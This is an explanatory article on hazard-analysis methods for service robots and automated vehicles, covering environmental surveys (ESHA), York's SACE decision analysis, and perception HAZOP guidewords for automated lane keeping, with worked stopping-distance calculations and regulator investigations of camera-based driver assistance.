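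The first trials took place at a workshop in September 2011, with researchers from INTRO, a European project on human-robot interaction. A group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They found that water or broken glass on the floor could make the robot slip and fall, or lose track of its position. A doorstep could make it fall onto someone. The SHARD team had recorded spilled drinks as a result of the robot's errors, whereas this group considered what would happen when the robot had to drive across a spill. The participants skipped one column of the worksheet because they found it hard to fill in, and they needed help from the method's developers to finish.

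Another group at the workshop considered the search-and-rescue robot, designed for use in a collapsed building. To stop it from driving over an edge, they suggested terrain scanners, hooks that could grab the floor, and an explosive bolt to anchor it. They started entries for detecting and warning people but did not finish them. None of the researchers knew enough about search and rescue to judge with confidence whether they had found the important hazards.

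The largest trial was a 2012 master's dissertation on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student brainstormed dozens of things that the robot might meet, but did not visit a care home. The worksheet for a staircase shows how the method can reveal a missing capability. The robot's task list included detecting obstacles on its path, but the top of a staircase is a drop, not an obstacle in the usual sense. The student therefore added a sensor pointing at the floor to detect drops. Other suggestions, such as setting up a care home without stairs, were less practical.

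The staircase worksheet also omits a serious hazard. The user walks with one hand on top of the robot and could follow it over the edge. The worksheet lists the robot falling, hitting the user and burning someone with a spinning wheel, but not this. The hazard comes from the staircase and the guiding task together, so an analyst who considers only how the robot and the staircase interact can easily miss it. Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded from the workshop that analysts need some information about the robot's mission, although the survey is meant to be independent of it.

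The trials show that people with little training can use the categories to find plausible hazards. It is much less clear what the participants missed, because no separate group analysed the same robot by another method under the same conditions. Dogramadzi and colleagues planned a full analysis of one application to test whether the method is comprehensive.

### A child in the corridor

The guide robot's encounter with a child can illustrate the whole procedure. The student lists children's attention, speed, size and position, and adds that they may play with the robot. In the survey, a child visiting a grandparent is a human agent with no part in the robot's task. The robot has to pass without hurting the child or losing or endangering the person it is guiding.

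| Prompt | What could go wrong | Capability the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to interact | The robot doesn't notice a child lying on the floor | Detect people of any size and posture |
| Too little interaction | It notices a running child too late to stop | Estimate how fast people are approaching |
| Too much interaction | It responds to the child's hand as if it were the user's | Distinguish the user's hand from other people's |

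The running child makes the stopping distance much more demanding. If the child runs straight towards the robot at speed $u$, the delivery robot's formula needs an extra term for the distance the child covers before the robot stops:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + u\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

A robot with a speed $v$ of 0.8 metres per second, a delay $t$ of half a second and a deceleration $a$ of 1 metre per second squared needs 0.7 metres to stop before reaching a person who is standing still. It needs about 4 metres if a child is running towards it at 2.5 metres per second.

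Harder braking would shorten this distance but could make the elderly user fall. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, warn that an emergency stop can itself cause harm when a robot is helping someone keep their balance. If the guide robot brakes half as hard to protect its user, it needs 6.3 metres. Both distances are too long if the child runs out of a doorway 2 metres away. Passing doorways at 0.2 metres per second would reduce the distance to 1.9 metres with the original braking. A soft cover would also help, since a child can run into a robot that has already stopped.

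A less obvious hazard is that the robot can mistake the child's hand for its user's. The robot uses touch sensors on its top to check that the user is still following. If the grandparent using it lets go and the child touches the sensors, they correctly detect a hand and the robot drives on without the grandparent. A HAZOP of "check that the user is following" could identify "false confirmation", but someone would still have to think of a second person's hand as the cause. They are more likely to do so if they survey the people in the building.

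Adding "detect people of any size and posture" to the requirements does not give the robot the capability. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) suggests using the survey to decide which training examples a learned component needs. If every person in the training images is a standing adult, the robot may well miss a child on the floor.

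### Capabilities that nobody listed

A list of capabilities doesn't show which capability is missing. An analyst can apply guidewords such as "late" or "omitted" only to listed capabilities, such as "detect an obstacle". If nobody has listed "detect a drop", the analysis can look thorough without mentioning stairs.

Jatzkowski and colleagues' software adds missing capabilities, but only for road features that experts have already described. An engineer can use ESHA to search for more features. Dogramadzi and colleagues intended it to precede the usual analysis of internal failures, not replace it. In a capability-based method, an engineer could add each new capability to the graph and then examine it with guidewords like any other.

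### An environment with no natural end

A survey has no obvious stopping point. A café could contain a wheelchair, a wasp, a birthday balloon or a film crew, and any of them could matter. The number of combinations grows even faster than the number of features. Sixty features need 60 entries if examined one at a time, but they form 1,770 pairs, and the missing staircase hazard shows that combinations can be dangerous.

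Dogramadzi and colleagues answer that analysts need to cover every category, not every object. Everything is either part of the background or an object within it, and every object has some shape, so the scheme should cover everything. The logic is valid, but a complete set of categories doesn't guarantee a complete set of hazards. The category "human" includes every child, for example, but the analyst still has to think of a child touching the robot. The category "anything else" makes the scheme complete without suggesting what to look for.

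The argument also covers only what the robot can perceive, but a glass door may be dangerous because the sensors don't detect it. The categories also overlap in practice. For example, the care-home list includes water on the floor as both an ambient condition and a surface obstacle, although duplicates mostly waste time.

UK law provides a more practical stopping point, because it requires developers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Harper and Caleb-Solly interpret this as what a competent safety engineer would be expected to foresee and do, so a developer doesn't have to list every possible object. But unforeseeable harm can still happen, and Harper and Caleb-Solly accept that the remaining risk may be too high even after a developer has done everything practicable. They leave legislators to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

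Dogramadzi and colleagues also limit their claim to fairly simple robots that do a few tasks in predictable environments. They expect more sophisticated robots to need to identify unfamiliar things during use and work out how to deal with them safely. This would make the survey continuous, but the robot would have to detect the hazards its designers had missed, and it couldn't learn to avoid a glass door, for example, if it never detected the door.

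### The 2021 ontology

Harper and Caleb-Solly admitted that there was no objective proof that the original categories were complete. This mattered because the evidence in the legal argument must not depend on trusting the people who did the analysis. They therefore looked for an ontology, a formal classification of the kinds of things that exist and how they relate. It had to be complete, with a type for everything, and disjoint, so that nothing belonged to more than one type.

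Harper and Caleb-Solly found no existing ontology that met all their requirements, so they modified the Unified Foundational Ontology. It divides individual things into those that persist through time, such as a chair, and those that unfold over time, such as a fall. They considered this division incomplete and proposed two further types. They also wanted to include boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the centre line of a road, because people and vehicles change their behaviour at them.

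The 2021 paper sets out a plan and partly works out one modification. Harper and Caleb-Solly did not yet know whether all their proposed additions would fit together. They expected to be able to complete the most abstract layer, but thought gaps might appear when they applied it to a particular field. For example, even a few elements such as junctions, bends and straight sections can form an endless variety of roads. They argued that a formal scheme would at least show analysts where the gaps were. They planned a series of papers and a handbook, but in November 2022 Harper was still presenting the original guidewords.

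Completing the ontology would probably help developers defend an analysis more than it would help analysts find hazards. The 2014 categories already covered children, dogs and staircases. The weaknesses in the trials came mostly from missing expertise, unclear instructions and the lack of a real site to survey, none of which a better definition of "object" would fix.

### Later use

The Bristol researchers later tried ESHA at several workshops, including one at the European Robotics Forum in 2020. Harper and Caleb-Solly report generally positive comments, but most participants were robotics researchers and students, not safety engineers. The Bristol researchers had also begun using ESHA to choose test scenarios for a driverless vehicle by surveying its route. Harper recommends ESHA or an equivalent for construction robots, and the SACE guidance also includes non-mission interactions. These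 developments suggest interest in the idea but don't measure how well the method finds hazards.

A separate group took a similar approach at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Application of an adapted FMEA framework for robot-inclusivity of built environments* uses FMEA to examine how parts of a building cause problems for telepresence robots on the campus. It mainly aims to improve the building, while ESHA's developers want requirements for the robot. The two aims overlap, since the suggestions in the staircase worksheet also include a baby gate and a soft cover for the edges of the stairs.

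Analysts also continue to start from tasks. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* uses an adapted version of SHARD to look for deviations such as a robot moving without a command. Even at Bristol, Delgado Bellamy and colleagues, who include Dogramadzi and Caleb-Solly, used SHARD and STPA to analyse a robot that helps people put on a jacket. That choice is understandable because much of the danger comes from the task itself, which requires the robot to touch the person throughout.

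## An office delivery robot analysed decision by decision

Engineers can learn from a building survey that their robot will encounter visitors, glass doors and wet floors, but they still have to work out what the robot might do at each encounter and which of its choices could hurt someone. SACE, the University of York's guidance on building safety cases for autonomous systems, centres hazard identification on these choices. One of Hawkins and colleagues' main examples is a robot that delivers small packages around an office.

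The guidance has eight stages, and the search for hazards begins in the first two. In Stage 1, engineers define what the system will do and where. In Stage 2, they identify "hazardous scenarios", situations that could lead to an unsafe outcome. Both stages cover only hazards related to autonomy. Hawkins and colleagues assume that engineers analyse other hazards, such as a battery fire, with their existing safety process.

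### Capabilities, surroundings and scenarios

In Stage 1, engineers first identify the robot's autonomous capabilities and their limits, such as its reliance on a person to load packages, and then model its operational domain. They usually go back and forth between the two, because each affects the other. For example, if the robot travels between floors by lift, its domain includes the lift and anyone who might be inside.

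The engineers then write operating scenarios, each of which is a sequence of scenes. In one scenario, for example, the robot and a member of staff approach a right-angled corner from opposite directions.

If nobody identifies a scenario that occurs inside the domain, it gets no analysis and no safeguards. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend checking the list of scenarios with experienced reviewers, simulations and data from systems already in use. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) also treats generating scenarios as important for Stage 2.

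### Sixteen combinations

In Stage 2, the analyst gives each scenario a start and an end and lists the steps in between. At an "understanding point", the robot needs a fact about its surroundings, which the analyst writes as a yes/no question, such as whether there is an obstacle in the planned path. At a "decision point", the robot must choose what to do. The analyst also notes the robot's interactions with things in its domain, including non-mission interactions such as meeting a visitor who has nothing to do with the delivery.

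Suppose the robot is following its planned path and has to decide how to respond to an object in the way. It can continue at its current speed, continue more slowly, change path, or stop and wait. The object is either there or not, and the robot either believes it is there or doesn't. This gives

$$2 \times 2 \times 4 = 16$$

combinations. Hawkins and colleagues publish nine of them as an extract. The asterisks below mark the other seven, which extend the guidance's reasoning but do not come from it.

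| Robot's choice | Object present, robot aware | Object present, robot unaware | No object, robot believes there is one | No object, robot believes the path is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at current speed | Collision | Collision | No collision, but the robot ignored an apparent obstacle* | Safe |
| Continue at reduced speed | Less severe collision | Less severe collision | Small delay* | Small delay* |
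| Change path | Safe | "Not possible" | Needless detour, possibly into someone's way* | Needless detour, possibly into someone's way* |
| Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction, and someone behind may walk into the robot* | Possible obstruction, and someone behind may walk into the robot* |

The first column shows that the robot can correctly believe the object is there and still drive into it. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a robot that waits in a narrow corridor could block people who are trying to leave during a fire.

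False alarms are mostly a nuisance in an office, but they can be dangerous elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, which could cause a rear-end collision. If the robot detects an obstacle that isn't there and drives on anyway, nobody gets hurt. A test that only counts collisions would record this as a success, even though the same decision would cause a crash if the obstacle were real.

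The entry "not possible" is doubtful, because a robot that hasn't noticed an object could still change path for another reason, such as a second object, and this might take it past the first one or only partly clear of it. Hawkins and colleagues apparently reason that a robot can't steer around an object it hasn't noticed, but the guidance allows for an unaware robot that stops, so it is hard to see why one could not turn.

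The analyst can also grade outcomes by severity. In the guidance, a robot that hits an adult who is standing still may cause a bruise, while the same impact could break a small child's bones. A wet floor makes braking less effective, so a robot that slows down may still hit someone at a higher speed than expected.

### Leaving belief out of the hazard

The analyst writes each hazardous scenario in a fixed form with three parts: the operating scenario, the relevant state of the environment, and the decision. One from the table is:

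- the robot is following a planned path,
- a static object is in the path,
- and the robot keeps its current speed and direction.

Hawkins and colleagues leave out what the robot believes because belief states are "merely hypothesised causes of a failure". The robot hits the object whether it failed to notice it or noticed it and chose badly. The two collisions at full speed therefore become one hazardous scenario with two possible causes, and the 16 combinations reduce to eight pairs of environment state and decision.

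This rule is sensible because it stops engineers from settling on one cause too early. If they defined the hazard as "the robot doesn't see the object", they might improve the sensors and leave a fault in the decision software. A requirement to keep a safe distance from objects covers both causes. At this stage, Hawkins and colleagues want requirements to describe behaviour visible from outside the system rather than how a component works, so the requirement also still applies if the sensors change. The robot's belief becomes useful again when engineers look for causes, since a false belief suggests a fault in sensing or understanding, and a true one suggests a fault in deciding.

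The form closely resembles STPA's unsafe control actions, which also leave out the controller's mistaken assumptions until the analyst looks for causes. The main practical difference is that a SACE analyst lists the options available at one moment side by side. This makes it easier to notice that stopping avoids the collision but may block the corridor.

### An insulin pump

The same form works for a medical device. Hawkins and colleagues describe an autonomous pump that monitors a patient's blood sugar and can increase, decrease, maintain or stop the infusion of insulin. In one hazardous scenario, the patient's blood sugar rises and the pump maintains its current rate. The pump may have detected the rise correctly, but the harm comes from its decision not to act, which allows the level to become dangerously high.

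The pump's designers can't rely on stopping and waiting as the parcel depot's engineers did. Stopping the insulin is harmful when blood sugar is rising, and continuing it is harmful when blood sugar has fallen too low.

A yes/no question is also less suitable here, because blood sugar can rise, fall or stay the same. With three real states, three beliefs and four options, there are 36 combinations instead of 16. Severity also depends on medical details. A patient whose pump reduces the infusion during a spike could die if they have other health problems or if no clinician notices.

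One of the guidance's own safeguards shows why engineers have to repeat the analysis after each change. If the pump loses its connection to the hospital's patient records, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that engineers may prevent it from changing the infusion rate until the connection returns or a healthcare professional acts. The pump would then stay at its current rate, which is the hazardous decision if the patient's blood sugar rises in the meantime. This may still be the lesser risk if staff respond quickly. But in another of the guidance's examples, the pump's alarms must not distract intensive-care nurses unnecessarily, so engineers would have to decide how urgent this alarm should sound.

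The procedure stayed the same when applied to a hospital insulin pump instead of an office robot, but almost all of the analyst's inputs changed. Only someone who understands insulin can list the relevant states and judge the outcomes. The pump example also consists of short illustrations rather than a full table, so it shows that the format suits a medical device but not that the method would find the device's important hazards.

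### A blind corner in a university building

In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) had already tried this kind of analysis on robots they were developing for a three-floor university building. The robots open doors and use the lift through the building management system, and a central server assigns the deliveries.

Decision Safety Analysis has five steps. The analyst identifies the relevant features of the environment, lists the decisions and their options, and works through the combinations of reality, belief and choice. The analyst then records the hazardous scenarios and looks for ways to prevent them. For the last step, they use a flow chart of the robot's task and apply HAZOP guidewords only at the points that could contribute to a hazardous decision.

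In Osborne and colleagues' published example, the robot approaches a blind corner with a static object in its path. The corner may be permanent, such as a wall, or temporary, such as a bag against the side of a desk that blocks the robot's view. The table contains 14 combinations, including false alarms. Osborne and colleagues consider it potentially unsafe for the robot to stop suddenly when it wrongly identifies a blind corner. They rate the other three responses to this error as safe but caused by a bug in the path planning.

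The table leads to six safety requirements. One requires the robot to slow to 0.25 metres per second when approaching a blind corner. Another requires the building management system to enforce lower speeds near blind corners, which works for corners formed by walls but not for those created by bags. To recognise a corner created by a bag, the robot has to detect, perhaps with a depth camera, that it can't see as far as usual at that spot, so it also needs information about the building's layout.

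#### Speed and a second fact

The list of options is too coarse because it puts all reduced speeds in one row, and only some of them are hazardous. The table rates "continue at reduced speed" as hazardous, yet the speed requirement uses reduced speed as a safeguard. Suppose the object comes into view 1 metre ahead, and the robot has the half-second delay and braking of 1 metre per second squared used earlier. At 1.2 metres per second, it needs about 1.3 metres to stop and hits the object. At 1 metre per second it stops just in time, and at 0.25 metres per second it needs only 16 centimetres.

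The example also involves two facts, the corner and the object. For $k$ yes/no facts and $m$ options, the number of combinations is

$$N = m \times 4^k$$

because each fact can be true or false in reality and true or false in the robot's belief. Two facts and four options give 64 combinations, and a third fact raises the total to 256. The published table has only one column for reality and one for belief, and Osborne and colleagues explain that "true" means a blind corner is present. The table therefore doesn't show whether the robot knows about the object.

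This leads to at least one questionable rating. When there is no blind corner and the robot knows it, the table lists continuing at full speed as the correct decision. But the scenario still has a static object in the path. Continuing is correct only if the object is also absent, or if the robot deals with it in a separate decision. Such mistakes matter because analysts use the safe ratings to decide what the later HAZOP can skip.

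#### The comparison with a full HAZOP

Osborne and colleagues obtained 32 safety requirements from their analysis of the robots, three of them for the building management system. They then carried out a full analysis with HAZOP-UML, Guiochet's version of HAZOP for diagrams of a robot's tasks. This analysis took a lot of time and produced 834 lines but no further requirements for the robots. They conclude that their method is more efficient.

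The result is encouraging, and it makes sense that skipping harmless decisions would save analysts time. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and they do not report the hours spent or the number of lines it required. Both analyses relied on the same description of the robot's tasks. If that description had omitted the possibility of a child in the building, both could have missed the child. Osborne and colleagues recognise that the method depends on a complete domain model. They had applied it to only one robot system in a controllable environment, and they do not claim that it works generally.

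### Adding detail as the design develops

A complete domain model could become too large to use. Osborne and Hawkins (2023) address this problem with the same delivery robots in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. They begin with broad groups such as furniture, walls and moving objects, and add detail when a safety analysis shows that it matters, rather than describing every conceivable object by its size, colour and texture from the start.

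The engineers develop the descriptions of the capabilities, domain and scenarios together, in rounds. They start each round by making some design decisions, then update all three descriptions, analyse the hazards and write safety requirements. In the first round for the delivery robots, the analysis showed that the available sensors might have difficulty detecting some objects.

After choosing the sensors, Osborne and Hawkins tested them on three such objects: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. They varied the brightness, angle and colour temperature of the light. No single sensor detected all three objects in all conditions. They concluded that, without lighting, the robot needs at least lidar and a point cloud (a set of measured points in three dimensions) to detect static objects.

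The engineers also define a reduced operational domain, in which the robot can continue with restrictions such as a lower speed. For example, light of 11 lux or below is very dim, and Osborne and Hawkins say the robot is effectively blind if its lamps and infrared camera also fail. The robot therefore has to monitor the light level, the lamps and the camera. It also needs a margin between the light levels at which it enters and leaves the restricted mode, or passing clouds could make it switch back and forth. It might enter at 11 lux, for instance, but leave only at 15.

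This cycle makes the capabilities more dependent on technology over time. At first, Osborne and Hawkins list general abilities such as identifying objects and planning movements. Once they have chosen sensors and algorithms, they add how the robot performs each ability. A new sensor would therefore require changes to the capability descriptions.

Osborne and Hawkins tried their approach on only one application, and they say it has not yet been integrated with existing safety engineering practice. Their sensor tests are the most concrete part of the work. The paper doesn't compare the cycle with a more detailed model, so it is unclear what the engineers might miss by starting with broad groups.

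### What the analyst examines

In SACE, capabilities determine the scope of the analysis, but the analyst examines decisions. The Braunschweig engineers instead applied keywords to each of their protective truck's skills. This difference affects which problems are easy to see. For example, a SACE analyst turns "detect a person in the path" into a question with two possible answers, and neither covers detecting the person late or in the wrong place.

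For example, the delivery robot may be moving at 1.5 metres per second when it correctly detects a person 1.5 metres ahead and decides to stop. It needs about 1.9 metres to stop, so it hits the person at roughly 0.9 metres per second. In the table, this case falls under "stop and wait" with a correct belief, where the only listed problem is a possible obstruction.

Uber's software detected an object for more than five seconds before the Tempe crash, so an analyst who asked only whether an object was present would record a true belief throughout. The useful question was whether the object would enter the car's path. SACE gives analysts a place to ask that question, but they have to think of it themselves.

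Stage 6 of the guidance covers some of these gaps. Once a design exists, engineers apply HAZOP guidewords to its parts, then use FMEA when they know which components they will buy. Hawkins and colleagues explain how to interpret the guidewords for perception, where "part of", for example, can mean that the robot detects only part of an object. They also suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". These additions partly address Hawkins's complaint that HAZOP lacks guidance for autonomous driving.

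Hawkins and colleagues also warn in Stage 6 that a system can meet all its safety requirements and still be capable of something else hazardous. The office robot, for example, is strong enough to push open a fire door. The decision analysis offers little help in finding this hazard, because nobody gave the robot a decision about opening the door. Engineers would have to notice it when they examined the motors' strength.

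### Several robots and other industries

SACE treats other autonomous systems as things a robot may meet, but it does not explicitly cover the extra hazards that arise when systems work together. This is a significant limitation even for the delivery robots, which share a server. If two robots meet in a narrow corridor, each could decide to stop and wait for the other. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but together the robots block the corridor until someone moves them.

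Osborne and colleagues planned to extend their method to several robots and to series of decisions. The second extension would improve the analysis of the insulin pump. Insulin keeps working for some time after a dose, so several increases that each look reasonable can add up to an overdose. A table of decisions analysed one at a time would not show this.

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) adapts SACE for a proposed driverless light-rail system in Berlin. The adapted version, SACRED, has seven steps and focuses on cameras used to detect obstacles on the track. It divides hazards into physical ones, which concern the real world, and digital ones, which concern how the computer represents it. Analysts also interview train drivers or read past incident reports to find out how people prevent accidents now. This is useful because experienced drivers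 may know of situations that engineers would not include in a domain model.

The railway work is only weak evidence that SACE transfers to other industries. The train system was hypothetical, and Hunter and colleagues outline the steps without reporting any hazards they found. They leave a full explanation of physical and digital hazards to later papers. McDermid also co-wrote SACE, so the adaptation did not come from an independent group.

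Hawkins and colleagues published version 1.1 of SACE in July 2026, four years after the first version. They mainly revised Stage 8, which deals with verification, and made a few minor changes elsewhere. The guidance still says that "planned case studies and future experiments" will provide fuller examples.

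## Automated lane keeping and the need for technology-specific detail

SACE analysts define a robot's hazards without reference to its beliefs, which they consider later when they look for causes. For a car, many of those causes are in perception, where the difference between a camera and a radar matters a great deal. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, John Molloy and John McDermid of the University of York analyse perception in a car with automated lane keeping. Their worked example names the sensors but includes little about how they work, so it is a useful test of how far an analysis can go without technology-specific detail.

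An automated lane keeping system steers a car within its lane and keeps it a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Regulators have approved systems from Honda and Mercedes that let drivers do something else until the car alerts them to take over. A car that fails to detect a lane marking could therefore leave its lane while nobody is watching the road.

### A wrong model of the road

Molloy and McDermid introduce the term "hazardous internal system state" for a system whose model of its surroundings, or of itself, differs significantly from reality. The word "significantly" is necessary because no model is exact. Sensors have limited resolution, and their signals take time to arrive and be processed. In a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), a model that is a tenth of a second old can be wrong by 3 metres unless the software corrects for the delay.

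They set no threshold, and it would be hard to set one that always worked. An error of half a metre in the position of a truck 100 metres ahead hardly matters, but the same error for a lane marking could put the car's wheels over the line.

The system's model of itself also matters. If a car's software wrongly assumes that the brakes are working properly, the car may follow the vehicle ahead too closely even when it measures the distance correctly.

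A hazardous internal system state is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, much like a flawed process model in STPA. Molloy and McDermid assume that engineers have already used SACE or a similar process to identify the hazards of the whole vehicle, such as leaving the lane. They then look for wrong models that could lead to those hazards.

### Where errors come from

The model can go wrong at several stages between the sensor and the decision:

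| Stage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Sensing | The sensor is dead, degraded or malfunctioning |
| Perception | The software overlooks a sensor fault, misses an object, discards an object it can't classify, gives it the wrong class, or detects something that isn't there |
| Understanding | The software overlooks a perception error, or has conflicting information, such as a bend in the camera image and a straight road on the map |
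| Decision | The route planner overrides a correct understanding, for example by returning to a straight course after the car has started a right turn |

Cameras now rarely fail completely, according to Molloy and McDermid, but manufacturers have less control over intermittent faults and processing errors. Cameras also perform poorly in low light and in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. Some cameras take several exposures to compensate, and manufacturers often add radar or lidar.

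A learned classifier may output 93% confidence that an object is a pedestrian, but this figure often has no sound statistical basis, and such classifiers tend to be overconfident about things that were rare in their training data. Molloy and McDermid distinguish three sources of uncertainty: the model's fit, meaning the errors it makes even on good data of the right kind; poor data, such as a blurred image; and use outside the conditions for which engineers intended the model. An analyst who knows only that the car "detects pedestrians" can't tell which of these is likely to matter.

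### Choosing the guidewords

Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for analysing a whole vehicle, but they consider HAZOP a better fit for perception because perception processes a flow of information. They also looked at SHARD, the software version of HAZOP that the Bristol researchers tried on their robot waiter. SHARD implicitly assumes that each flow is fairly simple, such as a single number. A camera image contains much more, so Molloy and McDermid reinterpreted the original HAZOP guidewords instead.

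| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses a relevant element | A pedestrian partly hidden by a tree |
| More | Finds more elements than are relevant | A system that guides aircraft on the ground takes joints in the concrete for painted lines |
| Less | Finds fewer elements than are relevant | Several lane markings go undetected |
| As well as | Finds an element that isn't there | A Tesla displays a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
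| Part of | Misses an element that is there | One pedestrian standing behind another |
| Other than | Gives the wrong class | A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Gets the sign of a value wrong | A pedestrian who is walking away appears to approach |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than necessary | The car reacts when it doesn't need to |
| Late | Identifies an object too late for a safe response | The Tempe car predicted the woman's path into its lane only 1.2 seconds before impact |
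| Intermittent | Detects an object in some images but not others, or keeps changing its class | The changing classifications in Tempe |

They dropped "before" and "after" because the contents of the model matter more than the order in which the software found them. They added "intermittent" after looking at real malfunctions. An analyst could treat an intermittent detection as a special case of "no", but a separate guideword makes that case harder to forget. These guidewords also improve on the Braunschweig keywords for perception, which didn't cover time.

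Some of the entries overlap, and "no" and "part of" are almost the same. Molloy and McDermid suggest that analysts might be able to merge the entries into false positives and false negatives with experience.

Whether a deviation is dangerous depends on its context. The cloud formation would probably disappear from the Tesla's display as the car drove on, but a car that slowed down on a fast road because of the moon could cause a rear-end collision.

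### Two camera rows and a radar row

Molloy and McDermid divide lane keeping into five levels. The service, lane keeping, requires capabilities such as steering, which in turn require functions such as recognising lane markings. The two lowest levels are the implementations and the data sources, such as a forward-facing camera. Molloy and McDermid focus on the links between capabilities and functions so that the analysis isn't tied to a particular device or algorithm. However, they say the method is most valuable once engineers have chosen the sensors and the type of machine learning. Their example is therefore more general than the analysis they would want for a real car.

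These three rows paraphrase entries from their tables:

| | Camera, lane markings | Camera, curve ahead | Radar, distance to the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideword | Less | Less | More |
| Deviation | Too few markings recognised | Curve appears gentler than it is | Distance appears greater than it is |
| Effect | The car may follow a path outside its lane | The car doesn't slow down enough for the bend | The car allows itself too much speed |
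| Possible harm | Collision in another lane | Collision in another lane, or the car leaves the road | The car gets too close to the vehicle ahead |
| Causes | Camera fault, misinterpreted data, value out of range, obscured markings | Camera fault, misinterpreted data, value out of range, conflict with internal data | Radar fault, misinterpreted data, value out of range |

Everything above the last line also applies to other sensors. If the car estimated the curve from lidar or a map, an underestimate would still send it into the bend too fast. Even the causes are worded almost the same way, since the radar entry is mostly the camera entry with one word changed.

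That is a weakness because the underlying causes are quite different. "Misinterpreted camera data" could mean that the system mistook a seam in the road for a painted line, while "misinterpreted radar data" could mean that an echo bounced off another surface first. An engineer needs to know the specific cause to prevent either error.

The likelihood of a deviation also depends on the sensor. Software can estimate distance from camera images, but Molloy and McDermid note that the estimates have limited accuracy and are best at short range. If a camera replaced the radar, "distance appears greater than it is" would stay in the table, but the error could become more common, especially at long range.

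SHARD was rejected because of the richness of images, but most of the worked rows concern single numbers, such as distance, speed or curvature. The example is therefore weak evidence that the older HAZOP guidewords are better than SHARD's for perception.

At least one entry in the tables is also wrong. Automatic emergency braking acts too late if it overestimates the distance to an obstacle, as a later table in the same paper states, but this entry says that the car brakes too early and may frustrate the driver. The car in the STPA example travels at 20 metres per second and has to start its emergency stop 41 metres from an obstacle. If its radar overestimates the distance by 10 metres, the car starts braking at 31 metres and hits the obstacle at more than 10 metres per second. An engineer who trusted the entry would mistake a serious crash for an annoyance and might not write a requirement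 at all.

### From a row to a requirement

The analyst uses each dangerous row to write a "derived safety requirement", which either makes the cause less likely or limits its consequences. Some are simple. For example, a forward-facing radar can't correctly report a negative distance, because the other vehicle would have to be inside or behind the car, so the system must detect and reject such values. Even requirements that seem this obvious are worth writing down. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that killed two people partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

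The row about the curve needs some calculation. A car travelling at speed $v$ around a bend of radius $r$ has a sideways acceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{r}$$

and Molloy and McDermid cite a regulatory limit of 3 metres per second squared in normal operation. Suppose that engineers design the car to take bends at 2 metres per second squared. If the car estimates the radius as $\hat{r}$, it chooses its speed so that $v^2 = 2\hat{r}$, and its real acceleration is $2\hat{r}/r$. This stays within the limit only if

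$$\frac{\hat{r}}{r} \leq \frac{3}{2}$$

so the system must not overestimate the radius by more than 50%.

The estimate also has to arrive in time. For a bend with a radius of 200 metres, the car should slow from 30 to 20 metres per second. With a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, this takes

$$30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2 - 20^2}{2 \times 2} = 140 \text{ metres}$$

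The system must therefore estimate the bend's radius to within 50% at least 140 metres before the bend begins, whether it uses a camera, a lidar or a map.

Whether the car can meet the requirement depends on the technology. If low sun prevents the camera from detecting lane markings more than 60 metres ahead, the same calculation gives a maximum approach speed of about 24 metres per second, or 54 mph. The engineers could limit the speed in those conditions or add a map. But to do either, they have to know that low sun is a problem for the camera, which they can't learn from the requirement.

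### Glare and reflective clothing

The main objection to a hazard analysis based purely on capabilities is that it can miss hazards specific to a technology. Glare, for example, is a problem for cameras but may not be one for another sensor, so an analyst can't tell from the capability "detect the vehicle ahead" that glare matters. The analyst could survey the surroundings and list "low sun" as an ambient condition, but would have little reason to connect it with a missed vehicle.

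An investigation of Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, shows that technology-specific detail can matter in practice. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired visibility, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some of the crashes, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

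According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not concluded that the vehicles have a defect. In March 2026, it moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

In Molloy and McDermid's terms, these cars could have had two wrong models at once: a model of the road that lacked the vehicle ahead, and a model of themselves that did not reflect how poorly the cameras were working. A capability analyst could have identified the second problem by listing "recognise when visibility is too poor" as a capability and applying "omitted" or "late" to it. The entry would still not specify which conditions the software had to recognise.

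Reflective clothing is an even harder case for a pure capability method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, suggests in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothing designed to make people conspicuous to drivers may hide them from automatic emergency braking. Its researchers tested three 2023 cars, a Honda, a Mazda and a Subaru, with an adult-sized dummy. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Reflective Risks*, they dressed the dummy in black for some trials and added a reflective jacket or strips for others.

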